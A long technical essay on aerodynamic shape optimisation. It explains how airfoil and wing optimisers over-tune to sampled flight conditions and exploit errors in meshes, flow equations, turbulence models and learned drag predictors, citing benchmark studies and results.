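At high subsonic speeds, the feature that moves is a shock wave. Air accelerates over the top of the wing until it is supersonic, then usually slows abruptly through a shock, which adds drag. The shock's position and strength depend on the Mach number.

Drela optimised the RAE-2822 airfoil at Mach 0.74 and a lift coefficient of 0.733, using his improved constraint on the strain in the wing's structural box. The drag coefficient fell from 0.0178 to 0.0112, and the shock disappeared. The optimiser had flattened the front of the upper surface and raised a slight bump near mid-chord, which slowed the supersonic air gradually.

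At lower Mach numbers, the same flattened front made the air accelerate into a strong shock, so drag was considerably higher than the original airfoil's. Above Mach 0.74, the air accelerated past the bump into another strong shock, and drag rose rapidly. Drela called the 37% reduction "partially illusory".

Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, connect this narrow tuning with a proof by the mathematician Cathleen Morawetz. She showed that shock-free transonic flow around an airfoil, in air without friction, is an isolated case, and that a small change in Mach number brings a shock back. There is usually one shock at higher Mach numbers and two at lower ones. Eliminating the shock is therefore a poor goal for a wing that flies at various speeds. Poole and colleagues quote an account of NASA's supercritical airfoils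 that recommends accepting a weak shock at the design point to reduce losses at other conditions.

Drela's two-point run weighted Mach 0.68 by 1/3 and Mach 0.74 by 2/3. It produced two bumps, one at the foot of the shock for each speed, and no improvement above Mach 0.74. His four-point run used Mach 0.68, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.76, weighted 1/7, 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7.

The four-point airfoil was much better. It had some structural and pitching-moment faults, but Drela otherwise considered it an attractive improvement on the RAE-2822, largely because its drag began to rise steeply at a higher speed. Its upper surface looked smooth, but a plot of the pressure waves at Mach 0.76 revealed a bump at each of the four shock positions.

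### How many operating points are enough

Based on these runs, Drela proposed that the number of operating points must grow in proportion to the number of design variables to produce a smooth shape. With more variables, the search can form narrower bumps, and the operating points must be closer together for those bumps to merge into a smooth surface.

Suppose, for example, that the separation bubble moves across 40% of the chord over the aircraft's range of lift, and that the narrowest bump the design variables can form is 4% of the chord wide. About ten bumps would cover the bubble's path, so about ten evenly spaced operating points would make the bumps merge. Doubling the number of variables halves the width of the narrowest bump, so the designer needs about 20 points. The computing time also doubles, because each point needs its own flow solution.

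Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, turned the rule into a theorem. Let f(x, M) be the drag at Mach number M of a shape x with m design variables, with the angle of attack already adjusted to give the required lift. The search minimises a weighted sum over r Mach numbers. At the best shape, the weighted slopes cancel:

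w₁∇f(x, M₁) + w₂∇f(x, M₂) + … + wᵣ∇f(x, Mᵣ) = 0

Here ∇f is the gradient of the drag with respect to the m variables. Because the weighted sum of the r gradients is zero, they are linearly dependent and span at most r − 1 dimensions. If r ≤ m, at least one direction of shape change is therefore orthogonal to all of them. A small change of size t in that direction alters the drag at the sampled Mach numbers only in proportion to t². At an unsampled Mach number, the drag generally changes in proportion to t, so choosing the right sign for the change reduces it.

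Suppose there are two variables and two sampled Mach numbers, and changing the second variable by t millimetres adds t² counts of drag at each of them. At a third Mach number, the same change removes 2t counts. A change of 0.1 millimetres would add 0.01 counts at the sampled Mach numbers and remove 0.2 at the third. The search does not make this change because the third Mach number isn't in its objective. With one more sampled point than there are variables, the slopes can cover every direction, so there may be no change left that adds so little drag at the sampled points and removes much more elsewhere.

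The theorem does not give the size of the drag penalty, which could be large, as with Drela's one-point airfoil, or only a hundredth of a count. It also does not guarantee that m + 1 points will produce a good airfoil, since they could all be in the wrong part of the range of flight conditions.

Drela's reasoning about bump widths also suggests a limit to the rule. He observed that surface irregularities much smaller than the bubble had almost no effect on drag. Once the design variables can form the narrowest bumps that affect the flow, adding more variables should make the surface rougher without tuning the shape much further to the sampled points. The engineer would then need to smooth the surface, which Drela said was usual anyway, but might not need more points.

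A designer can also satisfy the rule by using fewer variables, which gives up some performance. Lyu, Kenway and Martins, in *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, measured the loss on an airliner wing optimised at one operating point. Reducing the shape variables from 720 to 192 increased the optimised drag by only 0.6 counts. With 18 variables, the increase was 5.4 counts.

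### Lowering drag across a range of speeds

Robust optimisation aims for a shape that performs well across a range of uncertain conditions. For an airfoil that must fly between two Mach numbers, one version minimises the expected drag:

∫ CD(x, M) p(M) dM

where p(M) describes how likely each Mach number is. A computer can't evaluate every Mach number, so it estimates the integral from a few. A four-point weighted sum is one such estimate. The search can lower it by creating a trough in the drag curve at each of the four points, which makes the estimate much lower than the true average. Each of the four drag values may be correct, but the average calculated from them is wrong.

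Li, Huyse and Padula describe a remedy by Huyse and Lewis, who randomly changed the sampled Mach numbers at every optimization step. A dip in drag at one step's Mach numbers then does little to improve the objective at the next step, so the search has to lower drag across the whole sampled range.

Their remedy, the profile method, keeps the points fixed but changes the weights. At each step it divides the predicted drag at every point by the current drag there, then looks for a shape change that lowers drag by about the same percentage at all points. If several changes meet this goal, it picks the smallest. The search stops when it can no longer make useful progress. These restrictions leave little room to lower drag at one speed by raising it at another, and they discourage unnecessary ripples in the shape.

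The researchers compared the methods on the NACA0012 airfoil with 20 design variables, a lift coefficient of 0.4 and four sampled Mach numbers between 0.7 and 0.8. They then calculated the drag at 24 Mach numbers in that range.

| Method (four sampled points) | Smallest reduction in drag | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points and weights | 46.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| Random points | 49.6% | 89.4% | 82.6% |
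| Profile method | 1.4% | 82.7% | 69.7% |

The ordinary method produced troughs at the four sampled speeds, but its airfoil had less drag than the profile method's throughout the range. The profile method gave a smooth curve but stopped too early. Li, Huyse and Padula attribute this to its reliance on local slopes, since no small step from its final shape reduced drag everywhere, although much better shapes existed further away. A trough in the drag curve is a sign of tuning, but an airfoil with a smoother curve isn't necessarily better.

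The starting airfoil explains some of this. The NACA0012 has so much drag at these speeds that almost any method can improve it greatly, and a shape tuned to four points can still be far better than the original at all the others. Drela's starting airfoils left less room for improvement. A team that already has a good wing may be better off with the profile method's smaller but safer improvements, especially since the team can stop at any step and still have a wing that is better across the range.

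With the ordinary method, the drag curve still had no troughs after 25 steps. They appeared only in the last few steps, so stopping a search before it has fully converged may avoid some of the tuning, provided that someone checks the drag between the sampled points.

Padula and Li put the two approaches into one program and tested 12 combinations of settings on a similar problem, again with 20 variables. One pair of runs, with 4 and 21 fixed Mach numbers, produced very similar drag curves, although under the strict form of Drela's rule 4 points should have been far too few and 21 just enough. Running 50 steps with 4 points took as much computing as 10 steps with 21.

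This is good evidence against applying the rule mechanically, but it is limited because both studies used equations for frictionless air, which has no boundary layer and so no separation bubble. Neither study could have produced the six bumps found on the DAE-11. Padula and Li's program also favoured the smallest shape change at every step, which would suppress ripples however many points it sampled.

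### An airliner wing at five conditions

The Common Research Model is an aircraft shape that resembles a long-range airliner about the size of a Boeing 777. Lyu and colleagues optimised its wing with 720 shape variables, using equations that include friction and turbulence. At Mach 0.85 and a lift coefficient of 0.5, they reduced the drag by 8.5%, from 199.7 to 182.8 counts, and eliminated the shock.

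The outer wing now had an unrealistically sharp leading edge. A sharp edge does little harm at the angle of attack it was optimized for, but the flow separates easily when the angle changes. The optimization tested only one angle and allowed the wing to thin to a quarter of its original thickness, so it did not penalize the sharp edge.

For the multi-point version, Lyu and colleagues averaged the drag over five conditions: the cruise condition, 10% more and 10% less lift, and Mach numbers 0.01 higher and lower. The leading edge became blunter, though the researchers thought a low-speed condition was also needed. The wing now had a weak shock at all five conditions, and its drag at the cruise condition was about two counts higher than the single-point wing's, but it performed well over a wider range of speeds and lift.

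Two counts is a small penalty, about 1% of the wing's drag. The multi-point run used five conditions for 720 variables, far fewer than Drela's rule would require. Its mesh had 450,000 cells, compared with 28.8 million for the final single-point wing, and a coarse mesh may miss small features of the flow. But the result suggests that a few well-placed conditions can remove most of the harm even when they can't remove every trace of tuning.

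### Buffet and the limits of averaging

Averaging drag over cruise conditions does not ensure that an aircraft can manoeuvre safely. As speed or lift increases, the shock on the wing gets stronger until the flow separates behind it. The shock and the separated flow can then oscillate roughly ten times a second and shake the aircraft, which engineers call buffet. European rules require a 30% margin between the lift in cruise and the lift at which buffet begins, enough for a turn at a 40-degree bank.

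Thin air at high altitude requires a higher lift coefficient, so buffet also limits how high an airliner can fly. In *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Kenway and Martins wanted to include this limit in the search. Simulating buffet's oscillation takes too much computing for a search that needs hundreds of evaluations, so they used an ordinary steady simulation and measured how much of the wing had separated flow.

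At each point on the surface, let θ be the angle between the local flow and the oncoming air. If cos θ is negative, the air at that point is flowing backwards. A yes-or-no test would jump suddenly as the shape changed, and gradient methods need smooth functions, so Kenway and Martins used

χ = 1 / (1 + e^(2k(cos θ + λ)))

with k = 10 and λ = −0.1. This is close to 1 where the flow has reversed and close to 0 where it is attached. They added it up over the surface and divided by the aircraft's reference area:

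S = (1/A) ∫ χ dA

A design passes if S is at most 0.04. This limit was chosen by comparison with an established method of estimating buffet from the lift curve. It also agreed well with wind-tunnel measurements of the Common Research Model at two Mach numbers, where strain gauges at the wing root had recorded when buffet began.

The constraint applied at two conditions. One was the cruise speed, Mach 0.85, with the lift coefficient raised from 0.5 to 0.65 for a 1.3 g manoeuvre. The other was Mach 0.89 with a lift coefficient of 0.456, which gives the same lift as in cruise because lift at a given altitude is proportional to M²CL.

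Kenway and Martins ran seven optimisations of the whole aircraft with 216 shape variables, and kept the wing at least as thick as the original at 750 points. They compared the results using the range factor, M × L/D, where L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio. An aircraft's range is proportional to this factor if fuel consumption per unit of thrust and the starting and final weights stay the same. They averaged the factor over Mach 0.83 to 0.86 and over the top 4,000 feet of altitude that each design's buffet margin allowed.

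| Conditions in the objective | Buffet constraint | Change in average range factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise only | No | −4.6% |
| Cruise and two near buffet, equal weights | No | −0.5% |
| The same three, with two-thirds of the weight on cruise | No | +1.1% |
| Cruise only | Yes | −0.1% |
| Five around cruise | No | +0.6% |
| Five around cruise | Yes | +2.0% |
| Five around cruise, with the lift coefficient free to change | Yes | +2.1% |

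The cruise-only design reduced drag by 3.4% at its design point. Its best range factor was also the highest of the seven, but it occurred at an altitude where the aircraft would lack the required buffet margin. In the conditions where it could cruise, the aircraft was worse than the original design.

Adding drag near buffet to the objective helped in one case, but the result depended heavily on the weights. With equal weights, drag at the cruise point was 2.8 counts higher than on the original aircraft. Weighting cruise more heavily gave a useful design, but Kenway and Martins chose those weights arbitrarily and did not expect them to suit every aircraft. A weighted sum also cannot guarantee the buffet margin, just as a penalty on missing lift cannot guarantee the lift.

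In the two five-point runs without a free lift coefficient, leaving out the constraint caused buffet to begin at a slightly lower lift. This forced the aircraft down to less efficient heights, and most of the gain disappeared. The comparison assumes that buffet sets the aircraft's maximum height. If weak engines set it instead, the gain should be averaged over the original aircraft's range of heights, where the design without the constraint gained slightly more (1.4% against 1.2%). The constraint would still be needed to satisfy the safety rule.

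Checking whether a design performs badly away from its design point also takes a lot of computing. Each map of the range factor required 400 to 500 flow simulations. The map for the cruise-only design took 1,270 processor-hours, compared with 900 for the optimisation. A team that skips the map to save time will see the 3.4% reduction but not the poor performance away from the design point.

### Choosing the flight condition during the search

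For the last row of the table, the search also varied the cruise lift coefficient, raising it from 0.49 to 0.52, and the other conditions moved with it. Poole and colleagues go further and propose using range instead of drag as the objective, so that a search at a single operating point can give a more robust airfoil.

They let the Mach number vary but fix M²CL, and therefore the lift force. If M²CL = l, the range factor becomes

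M × CL/CD = l / (M × CD)

so maximising range means minimising M × CD. Flying faster strengthens the shock. But flying slower requires a higher lift coefficient, which lowers the critical Mach number Mc, the speed at which the flow over the wing first reaches the speed of sound. The best speed lies between these extremes. Using an approximate law in which shock drag grows as (M − Mc)⁴, and ignoring all other drag, Poole and colleagues obtain

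M = Mc / (5 − 4 dMc/dM)

If the required lift is high enough, this speed is above Mc, so the best design has a shock and avoids the fragility of completely shock-free designs. In their optimisations, which again left out friction, this approach gave more robust airfoils than minimising drag did, without the extra computation of several operating points. They had to add a term for induced drag, because an airfoil analysed in two dimensions has none and would otherwise gain extra lift with too little drag penalty.

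A single range figure is easier to justify than a list of arbitrary weights because airlines care about range. But it leaves out everything else the aircraft has to do, such as taking off and maintaining its buffet margin.

### Cheaper sampling with learned models

Learned drag predictors could remove the main practical objection to dense sampling. Suppose a designer wanted to test 3,000 candidate cars at ten wind angles each, because crosswinds change the direction of the oncoming air. At the rates Fazliani and colleagues list, this would take 2.7 million processor-hours by simulation and 600 with a learned predictor. For airfoils, testing even ten times as many lift coefficients with *NeuralFoil* might take only about a minute.

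The surrogate's speed also makes it practical to use hundreds of design variables, which would increase the number of conditions needed to prevent tuning. The surrogate must also predict drag accurately at every added condition. If its training data covered only one speed or wind angle, sampling others would only add unreliable drag values to the objective. Someone must still choose the range of conditions. Lyu and colleagues sampled five cruise conditions, and their leading edge still needed a test at low speed.

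## Shapes that exploit errors in the flow simulation

Testing more operating points helps only if the solver calculates the drag correctly at each one. Every flow solver uses equations that leave out some of the behaviour of real air, and solves them approximately on a mesh. Both simplifications introduce errors, which vary in size from shape to shape. If two shapes have the same true drag but the solver underestimates one by five drag counts, the search will select that one. A search through thousands of candidates therefore selects for underestimated drag as well as for real improvements.

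### Newton's formula and a face covered in ridges

One of the oldest drag formulas is simple enough to break by hand. In 1685 Isaac Newton treated a fluid as a thin swarm of particles that never touch one another and that bounce off a moving body without losing energy. He ignored friction and turbulence. Buttazzo, in *A survey on the Newton problem of optimal profiles*, gives the result in modern notation. If Ω is the body's base and u(x) is the height of its nose above the point x, the resistance is proportional to

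F(u) = ∫ 1 / (1 + |∇u|²) dx, taken over Ω

where |∇u| is the slope of the surface. A steep surface adds little because the particles only glance off it. Dividing F by the area of the base gives a score between 0 and 1. A flat face scores 1 and a half-sphere scores 0.5. Among round noses without hollows that are as long as their radius, the best scores 0.37.

With no limit on length, a search would stretch the nose into an ever longer spike, and the score would approach zero. This happens because a constraint is missing, and limiting the height fixes it. But the formula still gives false scores for finely ridged surfaces. Suppose we cover a flat face with saw-tooth ridges 1 centimetre high. If the ridges are 2 centimetres apart, their sides have a slope of 1 and the score is 1/(1 + 1²) = 0.5. At 2 millimetres apart, the slope is 10 and the score is 1/101, or about 0.01. At 0.2 millimetres,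 the score is about 0.0001. Buttazzo makes the same point with smooth ripples, u = M sin²(n|x|), which never rise above the height M. As n grows, the ripples get finer and the calculated resistance falls towards zero.

The formula counts only the first time each particle hits the body. On the ridges with a slope of 1, a particle arriving head-on strikes one side at 45° and flies off sideways, having delivered half the momentum it would have given to a flat face. It then hits the facing side of the next ridge, which sends it straight back. The two impacts together deliver as much momentum as one impact on a flat face, so the correct score is 1 and the ridges do not reduce drag.

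The usual remedy is to allow only convex noses, which have no hollows, because a particle can't hit a convex surface twice. The problem then has a proper solution, but the rule excludes some good shapes. Plakhov (2014), in *Newton's problem of minimal resistance under the single-impact assumption*, required only that each particle hit the body at most once. For a circular base, this weaker rule allows shapes with less than half the resistance of Newton's best body.

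One could instead correct the formula by counting every bounce. *Behavior of convex surfaces near ridge points* (2019) notes that there is then no explicit formula, and that mathematicians study the problem with the methods they use for billiards. According to *Bodies of zero resistance and bodies invisible in one direction* (2008), the resistance of a body with a circular base can still be made arbitrarily close to zero, but never zero. These low values are correct for Newton's imaginary fluid but would be wrong for ordinary air, which has friction and whose molecules collide with each other. Buttazzo (2025), in *The problem of minimal resistance, old and new*, considers the model useful mainly for slender bodies, very thin gases and flight well above the speed of sound.

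### Seven airfoils and a second flow

In 2013 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) started a discussion group to compare optimisers on common problems. One problem starts from the NACA0012, a symmetrical airfoil, at Mach 0.85 and zero angle of attack. The optimiser must minimise pressure drag without making the airfoil thinner than the original at any point along the chord. The simulation solves the Euler equations, which describe air without viscosity. With no friction and no lift, almost all the real drag comes from shock waves.

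Six teams submitted seven airfoils, all designed with conventional optimisers and no machine learning. In *An Example of a Pitfall in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Destarac, Carrier and colleagues (2018) recalculated each airfoil's drag with the same solver on three meshes. The table gives the results in drag counts.

| Airfoil | Design variables | 65,536 cells | 262,144 cells | 1,048,576 cells |
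|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NACA0012 | – | 473.3 | 471.6 | 471.2 |
| ONERA, first | 96, then 127 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 36.7 |
| McGill | 16 | 69.0 | 40.6 | 31.8 |
| Toronto | 18 | 54.0 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
| Bristol | 8, then 15 | 106.3 | 89.8 | 86.1 |
| Boeing | 799 | 99.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 |
| NASA and Stanford | 7, then 15, then 31 | 84.9 | 55.1 | 44.7 |
| ONERA, second | 96 | 52.3 | 32.5 | 27.9 |

On the finest mesh, the reductions range from 82% to 94%. All seven airfoils have a blunt nose, a flat top, a strongly curved rear and a wide angle at the trailing edge. The rear is the part most likely to cause trouble in real air, because the flow has to slow down there over a short distance, which could make the boundary layer separate. The Euler equations do not model the boundary layer, so the search incurred no penalty for curving the rear more sharply. This is a guess from the shapes, since Destarac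 and colleagues assessed them only without viscosity.

In an assessment of airfoils at the design speed on three meshes, the McGill airfoil's drag rose to about 90 counts as the mesh was refined. Its designers had checked it with several solvers and found about 40 counts.

On the coarse mesh, the calculated flow had one supersonic region on each side of the airfoil, ending in a shock. On the finer meshes, the air sped up again after the first shock as it moved over the curved rear, then passed through a second shock, which added much more drag.

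Both flows can satisfy the equations for the same airfoil. The equation R(u; x) = 0 then has two solutions u for one shape x, so the objective J(u, x) has two values. A solver corrects an initial guess at the flow until the residual is practically zero, and which of the two flows it reaches depends on that guess.

To see which airfoils had this problem, Destarac and colleagues lowered the Mach number from 0.8505 in steps of 0.0001, starting each calculation from the previous solution. Six of the seven airfoils jumped from low drag to high drag just below Mach 0.85. The researchers then ran three of the airfoils on the finest mesh, this time lowering the Mach number and then raising it again. The McGill airfoil and the second ONERA airfoil jumped back to low drag, but at a higher Mach number than on the way down. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The design speed lay between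 the two jumps, where either flow can occur.

They also used the hysteresis to score every airfoil on the same basis. They ran 2,000 iterations at Mach 0.8505, where all the airfoils have low drag, then 2,000 at 0.85025 and 5,000 at 0.85. Starting at a higher speed and slowing down kept the six airfoils in the low-drag flow, and the table shows the drag obtained this way.

This was a fair way to compare the optimisers, which had all found the low-drag flow themselves. But it can understate a wing's drag, because an aircraft that accelerated to Mach 0.85 from a lower speed might get the high-drag flow instead. Even then, the McGill airfoil's drag would be about 90 counts, far lower than the original's, so most of the improvement is not in doubt. The switch between flows can be very abrupt. The second ONERA airfoil went from one to the other when the Mach number fell from 0.849425 to 0.849424.

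Only the Boeing airfoil changed gradually, and it had almost the highest drag of the seven. Destarac and colleagues see a strong correlation between very low drag and having two flows, but seven airfoils from one extreme test problem are weak evidence for a general rule. One team had found similar behaviour with a completely different solver, so the second flow does not seem to be peculiar to the solver Destarac and colleagues used. They also cite Ou and colleagues, who found multiple flows around airfoils of the same type when the equations included viscosity.

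A search can go wrong when the solver can compute two flows, with different drag, for the same shape. A tiny change in the shape can switch the solver from one flow to the other, and the search then counts the jump in drag as an effect of that change. If the solver stays on the low-drag flow, as it did for all these teams, the high-drag flow never appears in the search.

### Errors from the mesh

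The table also shows that mesh error depends on the shape. Between the coarsest and finest meshes, the calculated drag changed by 2 counts for the original NACA0012 and by 40 for the NASA and Stanford airfoil. The latter's nose is very blunt, so the pressure changes quickly there, and a coarse mesh turns part of this change into drag that doesn't exist. A team that tested its mesh on the original airfoil would have thought it accurate to about two counts, and would have badly underestimated the error for the shapes its optimiser produced.

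Here the coarse mesh overestimated the drag, so it didn't make any airfoil look better than it was, but it did change their ranking. On the coarsest mesh, the Toronto airfoil was second best and McGill's was fourth, 15 drag counts behind. On the finest mesh they had swapped places, with McGill's 11 counts ahead, so a search on the coarse mesh would have rejected the better shape.

Mesh errors can also create false optima. XFoil divides an airfoil's surface into short panels, which act much like mesh cells. In *To CFD or Not to CFD?*, Adler, Gray and Martins started a gradient search from the same airfoil at angles of attack of 4° and 5°, and got two different designs. Both runs ended normally. The drag of shapes between the two designs showed regular ripples less than one count deep. From each dip to the next, the point where the boundary layer became turbulent moved one panel further along.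 The ripples were errors in the simulation, but each was deep enough to stop the search. Doubling the number of panels made the ripples shorter but did not remove them.

### Physics that the equations leave out

Even a perfect mesh would leave errors in the simulation, because the equations themselves are incomplete. Adler and colleagues ran more than 500 airfoil optimisations to compare two programs that leave out different physics. XFoil estimates where the boundary layer changes from laminar to turbulent, but it can't represent shock waves. ADflow, the CFD solver in MACH-Aero, can represent shocks, but it treats the boundary layer as turbulent from the start. The problem was the same for both programs, with a lift coefficient of 0.5 and minimum values for the airfoil's area, nose radius and thickness.

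In the first set of runs, the researchers designed airfoils with XFoil and ADflow at Mach numbers from 0.1 to 0.8, then used ADflow to calculate the drag of them all. The XFoil airfoils did well up to Mach 0.65, but above that speed strong shocks formed on them. At Mach 0.8 they had more than four times the drag of the ADflow airfoil, which remained free of shocks. XFoil had produced much the same shape at every speed because its equations did not penalize shapes that cause shocks.

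The second set held the Mach number at 0.3 and varied the Reynolds number, which relates an object's size and speed to the viscosity of the air. It is a few hundred thousand for a model aircraft and around ten million for an airliner. This time the researchers evaluated the results with XFoil, and the airfoils optimized with XFoil had 20 to 25 counts less drag than those optimized with ADflow throughout the range. They had shapes that keep the boundary layer laminar for longer, which the ADflow search couldn't find because ADflow's equations don't account for the lower drag of laminar flow.

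Some of that advantage may not be real. As the Reynolds number increased, the search using XFoil produced thicker airfoils, with the thickest part further back. Adler and colleagues think that, above a Reynolds number of ten million, the flow around such thick shapes would probably separate and add drag that XFoil fails to predict. They call these designs impractical. An airfoil will usually perform well in the solver used to design it, so good results from that solver don't verify the design.

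Adler and colleagues point out that an experienced engineer who knows what a program omits can allow for it when shaping an airfoil by hand, but an optimiser can't.

### Errors from turbulence models

Simulating every eddy in a turbulent flow takes far too much computing for design work. Solvers such as ADflow therefore use the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations, which describe the average flow. A turbulence model estimates the effect of the eddies on that average, using constants that researchers have adjusted to fit known flows. The model is less accurate when the flow separates from the surface than when it follows it.

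Fidkowski (2022), in *Gradient-Based Shape Optimization for Unsteady Turbulent Simulations*, optimised airfoils with a steady RANS solver and then recalculated the results with unsteady simulations, which follow the flow as it changes over time. In one case, at a lift coefficient of 2.4 and a Reynolds number of one million, the RANS solver gave its optimised airfoil a drag coefficient of 0.0275. The unsteady simulation gave 0.0321, which is 17% higher.

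He also used a small neural network to adjust the turbulence model until the model's results matched the average of the unsteady flow, and then continued the search with the corrected model. At a lift coefficient of 2.4, this search reduced the unsteady drag coefficient from 0.0321 to 0.0308, an improvement of 4%.

The difference was larger at a Reynolds number of 10,000, far below the range where the turbulence model works well. The ordinary RANS solver predicted that the air would follow the upper surface of its optimised airfoil, but in the unsteady simulation the flow separated and left a wide wake. That airfoil's drag coefficient in the unsteady simulation was 0.0259, compared with 0.0212 for the airfoil from the corrected search. When Fidkowski started the ordinary RANS search from the better airfoil, it returned to the worse one, increasing the unsteady drag by 22% while lowering the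 drag that the RANS solver calculated.

A solver can also mislead a search without making any shape look better than it is. When Fidkowski maximised lift instead, the steady solver underestimated the lift of both resulting airfoils:

| Airfoil | Lift coefficient, steady solver | Lift coefficient, unsteady simulation |
|---|---|---|
| From the ordinary RANS search | 1.93 | 2.71 |
| From the corrected search | 1.85 | 2.94 |

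The steady solver put them in the wrong order, and that was enough to make the search choose the worse airfoil.

The unsteady simulations are also approximations. Fidkowski ran them in two dimensions, with a deliberately simple treatment of turbulence at the higher Reynolds number, and assumed that they were closer to reality than the steady solver. His results therefore show how strongly the optimal shape depends on the turbulence model, but not how much drag any of these airfoils would have in a wind tunnel.

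### Shapes for which the simulation fails

Sometimes the solver fails to produce a result, which can happen when the mesh becomes too distorted or the calculation never settles on a consistent flow. He, Li and colleagues list shock waves and separated flow as causes of solver failure in another of the AIAA group's problems, which uses the RAE 2822 airfoil. They add that engineers often have to find workable settings for the solver and the optimiser by trial and error.

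*On the Challenges of Surrogate-Based Aerodynamic Shape Optimisation* (Rasines and Verstraete) studies an airfoil problem with ten design variables, where the goal was to improve both the lift-to-drag ratio and the speed at which drag starts to rise steeply. About 96% of the shapes in the first random sample failed, both with MSES, a fast solver, and with SU2, a RANS solver. Searching 150,000 shapes with MSES lowered the failure rate near the best designs to 45%.

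Most of the failures, 71% with MSES and 67% with SU2, were shapes that violated the problem's geometric constraints and so were unacceptable anyway. The rest, roughly three in ten, were acceptable shapes. With MSES, failures clustered around the best designs, so discarding every failed shape could lose some of the best candidates.

A failed run gives no information about a shape's drag. The search can record a bad score for that shape, as Dussauge's team did, but this does more harm if the search uses a surrogate. The surrogate fits a smooth surface through all the scores, including the invented ones, so its predictions also get worse for nearby shapes that may be good. Rasines and Verstraete measured how much of the best known set of trade-offs each search recovered. With MSES, the search that recorded bad scores recovered 47%, while the best alternative recovered 80%.

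With MSES, ignoring the failures worked almost as well as the best method, at 78%. With SU2 it was the worst of the methods they tried, at 43%. The best method there, which made sure that the first sample contained only geometrically acceptable shapes, reached 58%. They suggest that ignoring failures works when the failures are scattered almost at random, as with MSES, and works badly when they follow a pattern. They expect the results to depend heavily on the problem.

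A flow calculation that stops before it converges may be more dangerous than one that crashes, because it still produces a drag value. On the medium mesh, the McGill airfoil's calculation never fully converged, and Destarac and colleagues called the resulting drag value dubious. In their later Mach sweeps, they discarded unconverged solutions if the drag was uncertain by 0.01 counts or more. An automatic search needs a similar rule, or it may accept a low drag value from an unconverged calculation.

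### What better simulation costs

Engineers have standard defences against these errors. For mesh errors, they repeat the calculation on finer meshes. If halving the cell width divides the error by four, as it should with a typical solver, then

exact drag ≈ fine-mesh drag − (medium-mesh drag − fine-mesh drag) / 3

For the second ONERA airfoil this gives 27.9 − (32.5 − 27.9)/3, or about 26.4 counts. As a check, the first mesh refinement should reduce the drag about four times as much as the second. For this airfoil the reductions are 19.8 and 4.6 counts, a ratio of 4.3. For the NASA and Stanford airfoil they are 29.8 and 10.4 counts, a ratio of only 2.9, so the formula is less reliable there. Destarac and colleagues decided not to use extrapolated values, partly because their coarsest mesh was too coarse.

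Halving the cell width takes four times as many cells in two dimensions and eight times as many in three. Lyu and colleagues used a mesh two halvings finer for their final single-point wing than for their five-condition wing. Most teams have the computing time to use a mesh that fine for the last few designs, but not for every pass of the search.

An adapted mesh saves cells by refining only the places that matter for drag. The adjoint vector v, which the search already uses to compute slopes, shows where they are. Take the flow from the coarse mesh, transfer it to a finer one and call it u_c. It won't quite satisfy the equations there, so it leaves a residual R(u_c). To a first approximation, the error in the objective is

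J(u_c) − J(u) ≈ vᵀR(u_c)

where u is the fine-mesh solution and v is the adjoint vector on the fine mesh. The right-hand side is a sum over cells, and the software splits the cells that contribute most. It has to repeat this as the shape changes, because the shock or the blunt nose that needs small cells may not have existed on the starting airfoil. The estimate also assumes that the two flows are close together, so it can't warn of a second flow like those in the AIAA benchmark.

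Neither method corrects a turbulence model or adds a missing boundary layer. That requires more detailed equations, which take much longer to solve. According to Fidkowski, an unsteady simulation takes orders of magnitude longer than a steady one. The ordinary adjoint method also fails when the simulated flow is chaotic, because the sensitivities it calculates grow without limit as the adjoint solution runs backwards in time. Adler and colleagues say that searches based on large-eddy simulation, which calculates the larger eddies directly, have so far been limited to gradient-free methods with few design variables, and they consider this impractical for common use.

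Fidkowski's method compromises by searching with a steady solver and running the unsteady simulation only two to four times, to correct the turbulence model near the current shape. The correction applies only to similar shapes and conditions, so the network that learns it must be retrained after the shape has changed.

Even steady simulations can take a lot of computing time. In Rasines and Verstraete's problem, each airfoil needed eight runs of SU2, which took over an hour on a 32-core machine, so they halved the number of shapes their search could try after the first sample. A surrogate avoids most of this computing time during the search, but it also reproduces errors in the solver results it was trained on.

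## Shapes that exploit errors in a learned drag predictor

A surrogate also has its own errors, which are usually small for shapes that resemble the training examples but can be almost any size for other shapes.

### How a drag predictor learns

Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design*, trained a drag predictor for cars. They used a generative model to make three basic cars (a people carrier, an SUV and a sedan) and made 150 deformed versions of each. They calculated the drag coefficients of all 450 shapes with CFD simulations. They trained the network on 360 of the shapes, used 45 to decide which version to keep, and held back 45 for a final test.

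The network takes the positions of points on a car's surface and returns a single number. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the mean squared error

(1/N) Σ (Ĉᵢ − Cᵢ)²

where Ĉᵢ is the predicted drag coefficient of car i, Cᵢ is the CFD value and N is the number of training cars.

On the 45 test cars, the average error was 1.16%, or 0.0038 in Cd. The mesh added much less error. On a sample sedan, drag was within 0.3% of the value from a mesh with three times as many points.

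The network's average error of 1.16% applies to cars deformed at random within the same limits as the training cars. A search favours cars whose drag the network underestimates, so this average is a poor guide to the error for the car it selects.

A network with a lower average error can be worse at ranking cars by drag, and a search depends on that ranking. Fan and colleagues compared their network with two earlier ones, Transolver and DragSolver. Transolver had a slightly larger average test error than DragSolver (1.58% against 1.52%), but it put 90.5% of pairs of test cars in the right order, against 85.0% for DragSolver. The researchers' own network ordered 94.3% of pairs correctly.

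### Choosing the lowest of many predictions

A search can report a false improvement even if every candidate resembles the training data. Suppose it evaluates 10,000 candidates, all with a true Cd of 0.250. The predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005. (The average size of such an error is 0.004, close to the test result of Fan and colleagues.) The lowest of 10,000 normal draws is expected to lie 3.85 standard deviations below the average, so the lowest prediction should be about

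0.250 − 3.85 × 0.005 = 0.231

The search finds a 7.7% reduction in predicted drag, all of it due to prediction error. The predictor's expected error is zero for a candidate picked at random, but picking the candidate with the lowest predicted drag favors those whose drag is underestimated.

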